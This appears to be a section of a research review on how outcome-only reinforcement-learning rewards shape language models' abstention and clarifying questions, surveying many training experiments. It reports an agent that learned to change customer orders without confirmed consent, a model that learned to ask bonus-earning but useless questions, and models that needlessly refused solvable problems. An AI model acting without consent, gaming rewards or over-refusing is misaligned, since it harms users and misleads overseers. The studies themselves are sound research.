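The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every token the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. If the reference model often asks, the penalty pulls the trained model back toward asking.

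How much it preserves depends on its weight, w. Consider a single choice between asking and guessing, and suppose training finds the best balance between the average score and the penalty. The odds of asking are then the starting odds multiplied by

exp((x − p) / w).

When the date parser has nobody to answer its questions, asking scores x = 0 on average and guessing scores p = 0.3. With the original work's penalty weight of 0.04, a model that starts out asking half the time would end up asking about once in 1,800 attempts. The weight would have to be about 0.27 for the model to keep asking a quarter of the time. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which widens the gap between the two and weakens the penalty further.

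Many developers use a smaller weight or none. *InfoAgent* (2025) sets it to zero to encourage the model to explore new strategies. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty for a similar reason, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current model, so if the model loses a habit in one stage, the penalty no longer helps restore it in the next.

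A penalty too weak to change the end result of training may still slow it down. *Explore More, Drift Less* compared a penalty weight of 0.0001 with no penalty on AppWorld. The two runs learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about 70 of the 90 updates, the unpenalized model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed. It ended at 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the penalized model. A model whose attempts are so similar would probably try fewer rare actions, such as asking questions. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't count questions and neither run had a user to answer them.

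Supervised training can help by giving the model examples of questions before reinforcement learning begins. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains a model to request clarification between cooperating agents, starts with logged cases and then adds reinforcement learning, arguing that imitation alone cannot teach a model when not to ask. But after supervised training on clarification dialogues, Li and colleagues' two models asked no questions on their main benchmark, even when the request was ambiguous. They began asking after reinforcement learning with an explicit bonus for questions. The bonus can favour asking only when some attempts in a group include a question and others don't, so the models had probably retained a small tendency to ask that showed up in training samples but not in the test.

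An agent that learned to ask questions from supervised examples may stop asking if nobody answers during reinforcement learning. In the simple model above, with no drift penalty, the share of attempts with a question falls from 50% to 10% in about a seventh of the time it then takes to fall from 10% to 1%. Real training software rescales its updates, so the ratio is only illustrative. Still, it suggests that much of the decline could happen before the success rate has moved very far, so a developer who wants to know whether the agent keeps asking should count questions from the first updates on.

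## Training experiments where the model can only answer or abstain

The simplest way to test whether an outcome-only reward makes a model guess more is to train it with no user to ask. The model gets one problem and can either answer it or write "I don't know". Since 2025, several teams have trained models this way, and some compared copies of the same model that differed only in the reward or the mix of problems used in training. These experiments measure abstention rather than asking, but they still test whether the reward changes a model's behavior.

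### Mathematics problems with a piece missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used proximal policy optimization to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. In the standard version of the training, a correct answer earned 1 and everything else earned 0, including "I don't know", so abstaining never earned more than a wrong answer.

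To create problems with no answer, the team also had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable ones by deleting a necessary fact, making the fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. One original problem describes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1. Somebody erases one of them, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. The rewritten version leaves out the starting number, so many answers fit. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

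Standard training made all four models abstain less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions in the study. On UMWP, a set of mathematics word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after it. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so some of the fall could come from thousands of rounds of practice at producing a number, regardless of how abstaining was rewarded.

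The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with rewritten ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table shows each model's refusal rate on 246 rewritten test problems that people had checked, and the unweighted average of its accuracy on five sets of solvable problems.

| Model | Refusals, standard training | Refusals, 10% mixture | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, 10% mixture |
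|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Three of the four models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on most unanswerable problems, and lost two to four points of accuracy. The loss varied by test set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.72 on MATH-500 with either kind of training, but fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 0.57 to 0.50 on a set of 40 competition problems. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the lost points came from needless abstentions or from worse mathematics.

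The mixture still uses an outcome-only reward, and "I don't know" on a solvable problem still earns nothing. The team changed only the problems, which all had answers in the standard training. So an all-or-nothing reward doesn't by itself remove abstention.

The models also abstained more on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of them after training on the mixture, compared with 9% after standard training. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, but all five sets of solvable problems were mathematical, so a model that refused factual questions in general would have had the same refusal rate.

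### Why one problem in ten can be enough

Suppose a model assigns probability s to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it does have an answer. In the mixture, answering earns (1 − s)p on average and abstaining earns s. Abstaining therefore scores higher when

s > p / (1 + p).

For a problem that the model would solve 70% of the time, the threshold for s is 0.41. A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would have to set s to 0.1 for every problem. Abstaining would then earn more reward only on problems it solves less than one time in nine, so it would answer nearly all the others. The models refused unanswerable problems at high rates and kept almost all their accuracy elsewhere, which means they had learned to tell the difference.

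The calculation also shows how well the model must distinguish unanswerable problems from solvable ones before it should abstain. When 10% of problems are unanswerable, the odds that a given problem is unanswerable start at 1 to 9. For abstaining to score higher on average at p = 0.7, the model must detect a feature that is at least 6.3 times as common among unanswerable problems as among solvable ones. The required ratio is 69 when 1% of problems are unanswerable and 1.6 when 30% are. At 50%, the model doesn't need to detect any such feature, because refusing every problem scores 0.5, and a model that always answered could match that only by solving every solvable problem.

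Shi and colleagues tried all of these shares, and their results roughly fit. Averaged over the three unanswerable sets, Qwen2.5-7B refused less than 20% of the time when 0% or 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, about 80% of the time when 10% were, and 95% when 30% or 50% were. The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused about 15% of the time until the share reached 30%, then jumped to about 90%. The small model may be worse at spotting a missing fact and so need the lower threshold. Or it may have abstained too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce abstaining, in which case a larger share would help by giving its rare "I don't know" more chances to be rewarded. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45, and the Llama model's fell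 from 0.36 to 0.25.

Independent evidence indicates that models carry some information about which questions they can answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each wrote its first word. It compared how strongly each model favored the likeliest word to begin an answer with how strongly it favored the likeliest word to begin a refusal. For a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this comparison identified which was which 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which often fail to abstain even though they register internally whether a problem is solvable. Training may therefore only need to teach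 a model to act on a signal it already has, which should take less data than creating one.

A signal as weak as the one Nguyen and colleagues measured couldn't explain the results in the table, though. If the measure follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of question, a model that solves 70% of solvable problems and maximises its reward on a 10% mixture would refuse only about a fifth of the unanswerable ones, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 90%. Working through a problem probably makes the gap more obvious, because a missing number shows up when the equations have no single solution. The edits by o3-mini may also be unusually easy to spot. But Qwen also had a refusal rate of 85% on UMWP, whose problems o3-mini did not write, so recognising those edits is probably not the whole explanation.

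### The same questions with a different reward

Other teams kept the questions and changed the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison. The team trained two copies each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions. One copy of each received 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, this gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The other copy received 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer.

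Before training, with retrieved documents in the prompt, the Llama model got 37.7% of questions right and 54.1% wrong across four test sets, and abstained on 8.2%. After training, the copy with the two-valued reward abstained on 0.1% and the copy with the three-valued reward on 36.8%. The Qwen model, tested without documents, abstained on 15.9% before training, 0.8% after training with the two-valued reward, and 68.5% after training with the three-valued one. Both copies of each model were trained on the same questions with the same method, so this is strong evidence that an outcome-only reward removes abstention in models of this size.

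Fewer abstentions did not always mean more errors. Under the two-valued reward, the Llama model stopped admitting uncertainty altogether, but its error rate fell from 54.1% to 47.7% because training also made it better at finding answers in the documents. A developer who tracked only the error rate would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of abstentions. When the Qwen model had no documents to read, its error rate rose from 61.4% to 70.6%.

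The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points for the Llama model with documents (52.2% to 44.4%) and by 10 points for the Qwen model without them. The Llama model's error rate also fell by 28.9 points, so it avoided nearly four errors for each right answer it lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error harms the user.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for errors at 1. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering becomes worthwhile at confidence levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On CRAG, whose training questions they used, the Llama model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively. Abstention rose with the reward, as the arithmetic predicts, but much less sharply than it might have for a model that could estimate its chance of being correct exactly.

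Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran a similar sweep with four-option medical exam questions. They did not test an outcome-only reward, but the setting that penalized abstention most comes close. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention −0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeded 0.25, the chance of a random guess being right. The two models abstained on 6.6% and 7.3% of questions before training and on none afterwards.

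The two models diverged when the reward for abstaining was higher. When abstaining earned 0, the confidence threshold was 0.5. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model, which had got 46.8% right before training, now abstained on 78% of questions, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had got 67.5% right, abstained on 16%. When abstaining earned 0.3, the threshold rose to 0.65. Granite then abstained on every question, while Qwen abstained on 41% and got 48% right. Granite behaved much like a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones and so abstains whenever its overall accuracy is below the threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's move from 0% to 100% abstention is too large to be noise.

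On open-ended mathematics, reinforcement learning alone failed to teach Granite to abstain. Before training, the model had written "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. The same problem affects rare questions. Supervised training on examples of abstention did teach the model to abstain, which it then did on 39% of problems, but it got only 35% right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

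### How much caution costs

How much accuracy falls depends mostly on how heavily errors are penalized. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and trained separate models with different values of λ. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary outcome-only reward. Answering earns more than abstaining, on average, when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose use the same threshold, but they put the penalty in the instructions, while this experiment puts it in the training reward.

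On hard problems from the MATH collection, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0) almost never abstained and got 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, the error rate fell to 6.25%, and the share of right answers fell by only about a point, to 87.6%. With λ = 10, the error rate fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and solved only about 63%. Raising λ from 0 to 1 thus reduced errors more than raising it from 1 to 10 did, and lost far fewer right answers.

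A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it got under 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. The comparison is not exact, because the run without a penalty needed slightly different training settings to keep its answers in the right format. With λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% after 80 updates and fell back to 10% by update 300. With λ = 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle, and training could not reverse this because groups of answers with equal scores give no signal.

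In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) changed both the problems and the reward. About 30% of the problems used to train their 3-billion-parameter model were unanswerable ones from Shi and colleagues' collection. On these, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also correctly explained what was missing, as judged by a second model. On solvable problems, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Correct formatting earned a further point.

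Liang and colleagues' closest approximation to outcome-only training left out the unanswerable problems. That model got 67.5% of solvable test problems right and refused 4.4% of unanswerable ones. The full version, which included unanswerable problems in training, got 57.2% right and refused 68.1%. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points, much of it through needless refusals. The full version declined 20.4% of solvable problems, compared with 0.5% for the model trained only on solvable ones. Liang and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved because the model got 48.8% right before this training. The comparison also somewhat overstates the effect of an ordinary reward, because when every problem is solvable, a penalty of 1 for "I don't know" discourages abstention more strongly than a score of 0 would.

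Without the penalty in the full version, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable problems but also 36.2% of solvable ones, and accuracy fell to 46.1%. The mixture calculation explains why. With no penalty, p = 0.57 and full credit for a correct explanation, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when s exceeds 0.36. The penalty raises this threshold to 0.61, so the model has to be fairly sure that a problem is unanswerable before it declines.

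Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a much more efficient way to make a model admit uncertainty. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1 instead of abstaining. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and q. A wrong answer scores −1 if the model states full confidence and 0 if it states zero confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p².

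The experiment used questions that need facts from two paragraphs, with one or both paragraphs removed in two thirds of the examples. The model trained with the ordinary correctness reward got 63.0% right, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. The model trained with the new reward got 62.1% right, with a gap of 0.03. The improvement was smaller on six other sets of questions that neither model had trained on, where the average gap was 0.46 with the ordinary reward, 0.21 with the new one and 0.40 before training. Part of the difference comes from practice, since only the model with the new reward had to state its confidence during training.

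Because p² is never negative, this reward still favours a guess over an abstention that scores 0. An agent trained on it would still pick a date format when it had a 30% chance of being right, and would report a confidence of about 0.3. That number is useful to a user who reads the report, or to a harness that stops the agent when its confidence is low, but reporting it doesn't in itself make the agent stop.

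### Reasoning models and their predecessors

These experiments used small models and custom rewards, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested released models. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary details. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

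The team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct respectively. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average, with drops in mathematics and science too. They often invented the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made them worse at abstaining.

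This is often cited as evidence against outcome-only rewards, but the evidence is indirect. The developers trained both models to imitate reasoning written by other models, without using reinforcement learning at that step. Their tendency not to abstain could have come from a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning, or from example answers that nearly always reached a solution.

Tülu 3 is an open model series with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its later training as a whole improved abstention in most situations, though not when the context lacked necessary details. But the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made abstention worse. That stage used outcome-only rewards, and it is the only difference between the checkpoints before and after it. No parallel run used a different reward, so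 the comparison is weaker than the one by Wei and colleagues, but it comes from a general-purpose training pipeline.

### "I don't know" in place of a question

The largest model trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading released agent. Nearly all the problems were mathematics, logic puzzles or factual questions, and the models answered each in one go. A larger model might be better at spotting a missing detail, which would make a small share of unanswerable tasks more effective. It might also be better at guessing, which would raise the threshold for abstaining.

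The lack of reward for asking is probably a bigger problem than size. In many of the rewritten problems, the person who set the problem would know what is missing, such as the fact that the numbers in the blackboard problem start with 1. But the reward in the mixture required the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that asked "What is the first number?" would have scored 0, the same as the model that answered 37. This kind of training teaches a model to notice that something is missing, which it must do before it can ask. It also teaches the model to end the exchange there, and might even make questions rarer.

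Abstain-R1 comes closest to training a model to ask, because most of its reward for an unanswerable problem depends on naming what is missing. The full version did this correctly on 55.1% of such problems, compared with 3.1% for the version trained without unanswerable problems. Writing "the problem doesn't give the first number" is close to asking for that number. During training, however, nobody supplied the missing information, so the model never learned whether having it would have helped. Liang and colleagues also left out unclear requests, such as those with vague references, which are among the requests an agent would most need to ask about.

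*AbstentionBench* accepts a clarifying question but counts it as a form of abstention. In one of its examples, a dog owner states a dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. "I can't answer that" and "How much does she weigh?" both count as correct, though only the second tells the owner what information is missing. The 24% drop in abstention therefore doesn't show which kind of response the reasoning models gave less often.

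## Training experiments where someone answers the question

Four teams have trained models with a simulated user who answers their questions. Each reports results with a reward that is based on the final result and includes no bonus for asking. If training favors the behavior with the highest expected reward, these models should keep asking, or start to, whenever a reply raises the chance of success enough to outweigh any reward lost by asking.

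Khebour and Krishnaswamy used their shopping task, where each question lowers the score by 0.1. Li and colleagues used questions about financial tables, such as one asking for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists amounts for two years. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems that the simulated user first states ambiguously. Bao and colleagues trained customer-service and booking agents, some with users whose replies were missing sentences.

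| Training task | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping references | Ambiguous references on which the model asked at least once | 100% | 100% |
| Financial tables | Ambiguous questions on which the model asked | 0% | 8.7% |
| Mathematics problems | Turns with the user per problem | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| Retail service | Cases where the agent went ahead although the user's "yes" had not arrived | 18% | 78% |

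The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. The models have 4 to 7 billion parameters. No team counted the questions asked by a matched copy trained with nobody to answer, so the results can't isolate the effect of having a user. However, the differences between the results suggest what else affects whether a model asks.

### When the model already asks

Before any training, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model asked no question for 73.9% of ambiguous references, and asked one for 51.9% of the references that needed none. Even these figures make the model look better than it was, because they count any reply that ends in a question mark as a question. On a smaller development set, 368 of its first replies counted as questions, but 234 of those were offers, such as adding the item to the user's cart, and six asked which object the user meant. The prompt said only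 that the model was a shopping assistant, so the test measures how the model tends to reply rather than its ability to ask.

The team then trained the model to imitate an oracle, a program that knows the right object and always asks about the attribute that best separates the remaining candidates. After training, the model asked a question every time a reference was ambiguous and never otherwise. This decision is easier than the one most agents face, because an unambiguous reference comes with a list of only one object. The model learned it almost perfectly from just 150 examples.

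GRPO training started from this model, with a reward that clearly favours asking. On the test set, the models from all five training runs still asked about every ambiguous reference. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not always remove a habit of asking when the reward favours it. However, each run made only 38 to 66 updates, and the average reward fell from 0.938 to 0.926.

On the development set, however, the same five runs left an average of 20% of ambiguous references without a question, with a standard deviation of 0.447. Five runs would produce these figures if one never asked and the other four always did. The average accuracy of 93.2% is also consistent with this, since a policy that never asks gets 76.1% on that set. Khebour and Krishnaswamy don't explain why the results differ between the two sets, so their finding that GRPO kept asking on every run holds only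 for the test set.

Agents asked second questions less reliably than first ones, even on the test set. After about 8,000 training episodes, the agent in one run stopped asking them, and by the end it answered after a single question on 84% of the references that needed two or more. Skipping the second question loses a lot of reward. For example, if there are four equally likely candidates and each question halves the list, guessing at once averages −0.5, guessing after one question averages −0.1, and asking twice before answering earns 0.8, so the second question adds more reward than the first. But references that need at least two questions make up only 9% of the test set, so the agent's overall reward was still 0.881.

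GRPO's reward scaling may have weakened the habit of asking. Suppose two candidates remain after the first question. In a group of four attempts, three ask the second question and answer correctly, earning 0.8 each, while one guesses. The guess earns 0.9 if it is right and −1.1 if it is wrong, so on average it earns 0.9 less than asking. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so one attempt that differs from three identical ones always gets an advantage of +1.73 or −1.73, regardless of the size of the difference. Since the guess is right half the time, these advantages average to zero, and the update doesn't discourage guessing on average.

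This depends on the penalty for asking questions. Without one, a lucky guess would earn the same reward as the other three attempts and produce no update, so only unlucky guesses would affect training. Any penalty, however small, gives the lucky guess a higher reward than the others. This effect could explain how occasional guessing became established, but it can't by itself explain a run in which the agent almost entirely stopped asking second questions. Once two of the four attempts guess, their average advantage is −0.27, so the update discourages guessing.

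Chen and colleagues' model also asked questions before reinforcement learning, and it asked more afterward. The team had first trained it on worked solutions into which GPT-4o-mini inserted questions and replies, at the points where the model that wrote the solution had been least certain. The simplest reward they used in reinforcement learning gave credit only for a correct answer and didn't penalize questions, up to a limit of five turns. With this reward, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 27.5%, and turns with the user rose from 1.22 to 2.04 per problem.

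The team's full reward adds a bonus for helpful questions when the answer is correct, and the bonus shrinks with each further question. With this reward, the model reached 32.7% accuracy and averaged 1.80 turns. The outcome-only reward produced more questions but fewer right answers than this one, which was designed to encourage good questions. The average number of turns doesn't show how many problems the model asked about, since it could have asked repeatedly on some and never on others. The problems were also unusually well suited to asking, because the opening request was ambiguous by design.

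### When the model almost never asks

By contrast, Li and colleagues' model asked no questions on the financial test set after its supervised training. The team then trained it in four ways, using a base reward alone, with each of two additions, and with both. The base reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so it allows partial credit but depends only on the outcome. The first addition uses labels that mark which questions are ambiguous. On an ambiguous question the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking, and on a clear one it loses 0.3 for asking. The second, called counterfactual information gain, credits each question the model asks according to how much the user's reply helps.

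| Reward | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions | Average answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The agent trained with an outcome-only reward began to ask the user for clarification, and it did so more often on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, although its reward included no term for asking or ambiguity. This suggests that such a reward doesn't always suppress asking. But the agent still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, even though a user was available to reply.

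The outcome-only run also missed a better strategy that its own reward would have favoured. The run with the ambiguity bonus asked far more often, and its answers scored 0.061 higher. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the whole improvement came from them, asking more raised their average score by about 0.38. The outcome-only run could have made the same improvement, but most of its guessing remained after 300 updates.

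Part of the likely reason is that the model asked too few questions to learn from. If each update used 32 problems, 300 updates covered about 1,500 ambiguous ones, with five attempts at each. A model that asked in one attempt in 100 would have asked a question on only about 75 of those problems. The bonus run started from the same model, though, so a few questions were evidently enough when each reliably earned 0.6 more than not asking. The outcome reward is less reliable because an attempt that asks a vague question or misreads the reply scores no better than one that guesses.

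The penalty for drifting from a reference model may also have held back the outcome-only run. If the reference was the supervised model, the penalty preserved a habit of not asking. Li and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.08. At that weight, in the formula for a single choice between asking and guessing, a gain of 0.38 multiplies the odds of asking by about 116. A model that started by asking once in 1,000 attempts would end up asking about one time in ten. This is close to 8.7% partly by luck, since nobody measured the starting rate and GRPO rescales the rewards.

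Li and colleagues did only one training run per setting, so small differences between settings mean little. They also list a penalty of 0.3 for malformed questions but don't say whether it applied to the outcome-only run. If it did, it discouraged questions in a way that a purely outcome-based reward would not. When the team removed the ambiguity bonus but kept the credit for information gain, the failure rate among the model's questions roughly doubled. Often the model wrote both a question and its answer without waiting for the user, or restated the request. The team also describes a run with a 3-billion-parameter model as outcome-only, but that run kept the ambiguity bonus, so it doesn't test an outcome-only reward.

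Another policy asked more often, even though its reward had no bonus. Li and colleagues quote results for this policy, which Berant and colleagues trained with a reward that subtracts a penalty for each question the policy asks. On the same kind of financial problem, it asked on 42.9% of ambiguous questions and 20.6% of clear ones. The comparison is loose because the policy used a different model and a test set balanced between ambiguous and clear questions. Part of the difference may come from its training method, which avoids reinforcing lucky guesses.

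### Questions that cannot change the score

Bao and colleagues found that outcome-based training made a retail agent less likely to ask a question that a user would want it to ask. Before changing an order, the agent can ask the customer to confirm, but the reward checks only the final state of the shop's database. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a user whose replies arrived complete, then tested it when the customer's "yes" was lost in transmission. The untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead with the change 18% of the time, while the trained model went ahead 78% of the time.

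The reward may explain this. If the simulated customer nearly always agrees, an agent that goes ahead without hearing the answer leaves the database in the same state as one that waits. Asking again can't raise the score, and it uses up a turn. Alternatively, because the "yes" always arrived during training, the agent may have learned that a confirmation request leads to the next step and never practised what to do when the reply is missing. The team did not train a version whose reward depended on confirmation, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

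The agents behaved differently when they needed the missing detail to finish the task. In another run, Bao and colleagues trained the same model while replacing up to 40% of the simulated user's sentences with the word "inaudible". The simulated user got no sign that anything was missing. When the lost sentence contained an order number, email address or similar detail, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases during training. The agent eventually got 94% of the missing details, mostly because the user repeated them. Recovering one took an average of 1.4 extra turns and did not reduce the reward. In the 2.8% of dialogues where a detail never arrived, success was 28.9 points lower.

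No rate is available for the untrained model, so the 76% can't show whether training increased this kind of asking. It does show that an agent rewarded only for task success can still ask often. An order number determines which row of the database changes, but in these tasks a missing "yes" usually made no difference to the final check. A developer who wants an agent to wait for consent therefore needs training tasks where the customer sometimes says no, or a reward that checks for consent directly.

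### More questions with the same success

The agents trained with incomplete replies had more reason to ask, but they did no better with users who gave incomplete replies. On ToolWOZ, a set of tasks that involve booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on complete replies succeeded 74.6% of the time when 40% of users' sentences were missing. The model trained with 40% of sentences missing succeeded 74.8% of the time in the same test. Gradually removing more sentences during training, or mixing users who had different shares of their sentences removed, didn't clearly improve the results either.

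Telling the agent to ask more did not help. Bao and colleagues added a prompt saying that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that the agent should ask the customer to repeat it before acting. The agent then asked five times as often after a reply with missing sentences, but success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for the trained one, both within the noise. Counting questions would therefore have been a misleading way to measure improvement.

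To measure how much the questions helped, the team took 150 partial booking dialogues with a missing sentence and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask the user once to repeat it raised success by 4.5 points, but making the agent ask whenever anything was missing raised it by only 1.3. Telling the agent which booking details it lacked raised it by 1.5. An audit later found that 39 of the 150 dialogues had lost no detail required for the booking. In the 105 dialogues that the original labels described correctly, asking once recovered 25% of the benefit of restoring the reply.

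Asking one question at a useful moment therefore helps more than asking many. The agents were also poor at identifying missing information. When the team asked them to list the missing booking details, they flagged 62–65% of the details marked as missing, but also 53–58% of those the user had already given. On the same test, a larger model flagged 75% of the missing details and 2% of those already given. The labels for this test came from the faulty set of dialogues, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the models is large.

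Bao and colleagues continued training two agents with different bonuses for asking, but neither asked more or succeeded more often than an agent trained for the same time without a bonus. One agent received an extra 0.1 for any attempt to repair a gap, and the other received it only when it recovered something the user had said. The first bonus added a distinct signal in only 6.6% of groups of attempts, and the second in 1.9%. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

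Li and colleagues had much more success with a bonus of the same size. When they reduced theirs to 0.1 and kept the credit for information gain, the model asked on 68.1% of ambiguous questions, against 17.1% with no bonus. Their scheme also penalized the model for not asking, so it changed the reward for every attempt at an ambiguous question, and it relied on labels marking when the model needed to ask. Bao and colleagues' agents had to earn their bonus in long dialogues where no such label applied to the task as a whole.

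### Credit for individual turns

GRPO assigns a single advantage to a whole attempt. Li and colleagues get around this by adding credit for information gain. The training software uses a frozen copy of the model to calculate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises that probability, the question that prompted it earns extra reward. For example, "Which period are you asking about?" earns credit when the reply identifies the year, while a vague request for more context earns little.

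This credit changed the quality of questions more than their number. Adding it to the outcome reward alone raised the asking rate on ambiguous questions from 8.7% to 17.1% and the average score of answers given after a question from 0.657 to 0.733. With the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, removing the credit but keeping the ambiguity bonus left the asking rate about the same, but the score after a question fell almost to zero because the model had learned to ask questions that earned the bonus without improving its answers.

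Bao and colleagues assign credit by comparing similar moments in different attempts. In their method, STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization), the agent writes a hidden note before each action that records what the task requires, what is missing and what it has tried. The software groups turns whose notes describe the same situation, then compares how those attempts ended. In their example, the agent has found a restaurant in three attempts but doesn't know the day. It succeeds in the two attempts where it asks for the day and fails in the one where it books without asking. The method adds −1.09 to the usual advantage for the turn where the agent books without asking, and an average of +0.54 for the turns where it asks.

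The cleanest test used a 2-billion-parameter model that had first imitated 33 of its own successful dialogues. The team trained it three times with each method, on bookings with users who lost 40% of their sentences. Success reached 62.5% with ordinary GRPO, 60.1% with GRPO plus the written notes but no grouping, and 76.8% with STAGPO. The improvement therefore came from comparing turns, not from writing the notes. The STAGPO agent asked more questions than the other agents compared, but its questions seem to have been more useful, since it needed fewer replies from the user and ran out of turns less often.

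STAGPO's advantage over GRPO depended on the imitation stage. Without it, STAGPO reached 67.1% and GRPO 72.0%. Bao and colleagues found that after imitation, the notes from different attempts matched more often, so about twice as many turns received individual credit. This is a plausible explanation for the advantage, but it remains a guess because they did not vary the imitation stage in other ways.

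Shared credit also rewards habits unrelated to the user. The GRPO agents exactly repeated an earlier tool call in about 70% of their training dialogues. Of those dialogues, 77–84% reached the 16-turn limit, compared with 27–41% of the others. STAGPO did not reduce exact repeats, but fewer of its dialogues reached the limit.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy separated deciding whether to ask from writing the question. Their method, BACE, freezes the supervised model and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. A small additional network then chooses between them. Before reinforcement learning, the software plays out both choices from the same point in 150 training episodes, so the network is trained on the reward for asking even where the model would have answered. After full training, the network followed almost the same rule in all five runs, asking while more than one candidate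 remained. On references that needed three or more questions, BACE asked the right number 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the supervised model and 35% for GRPO.

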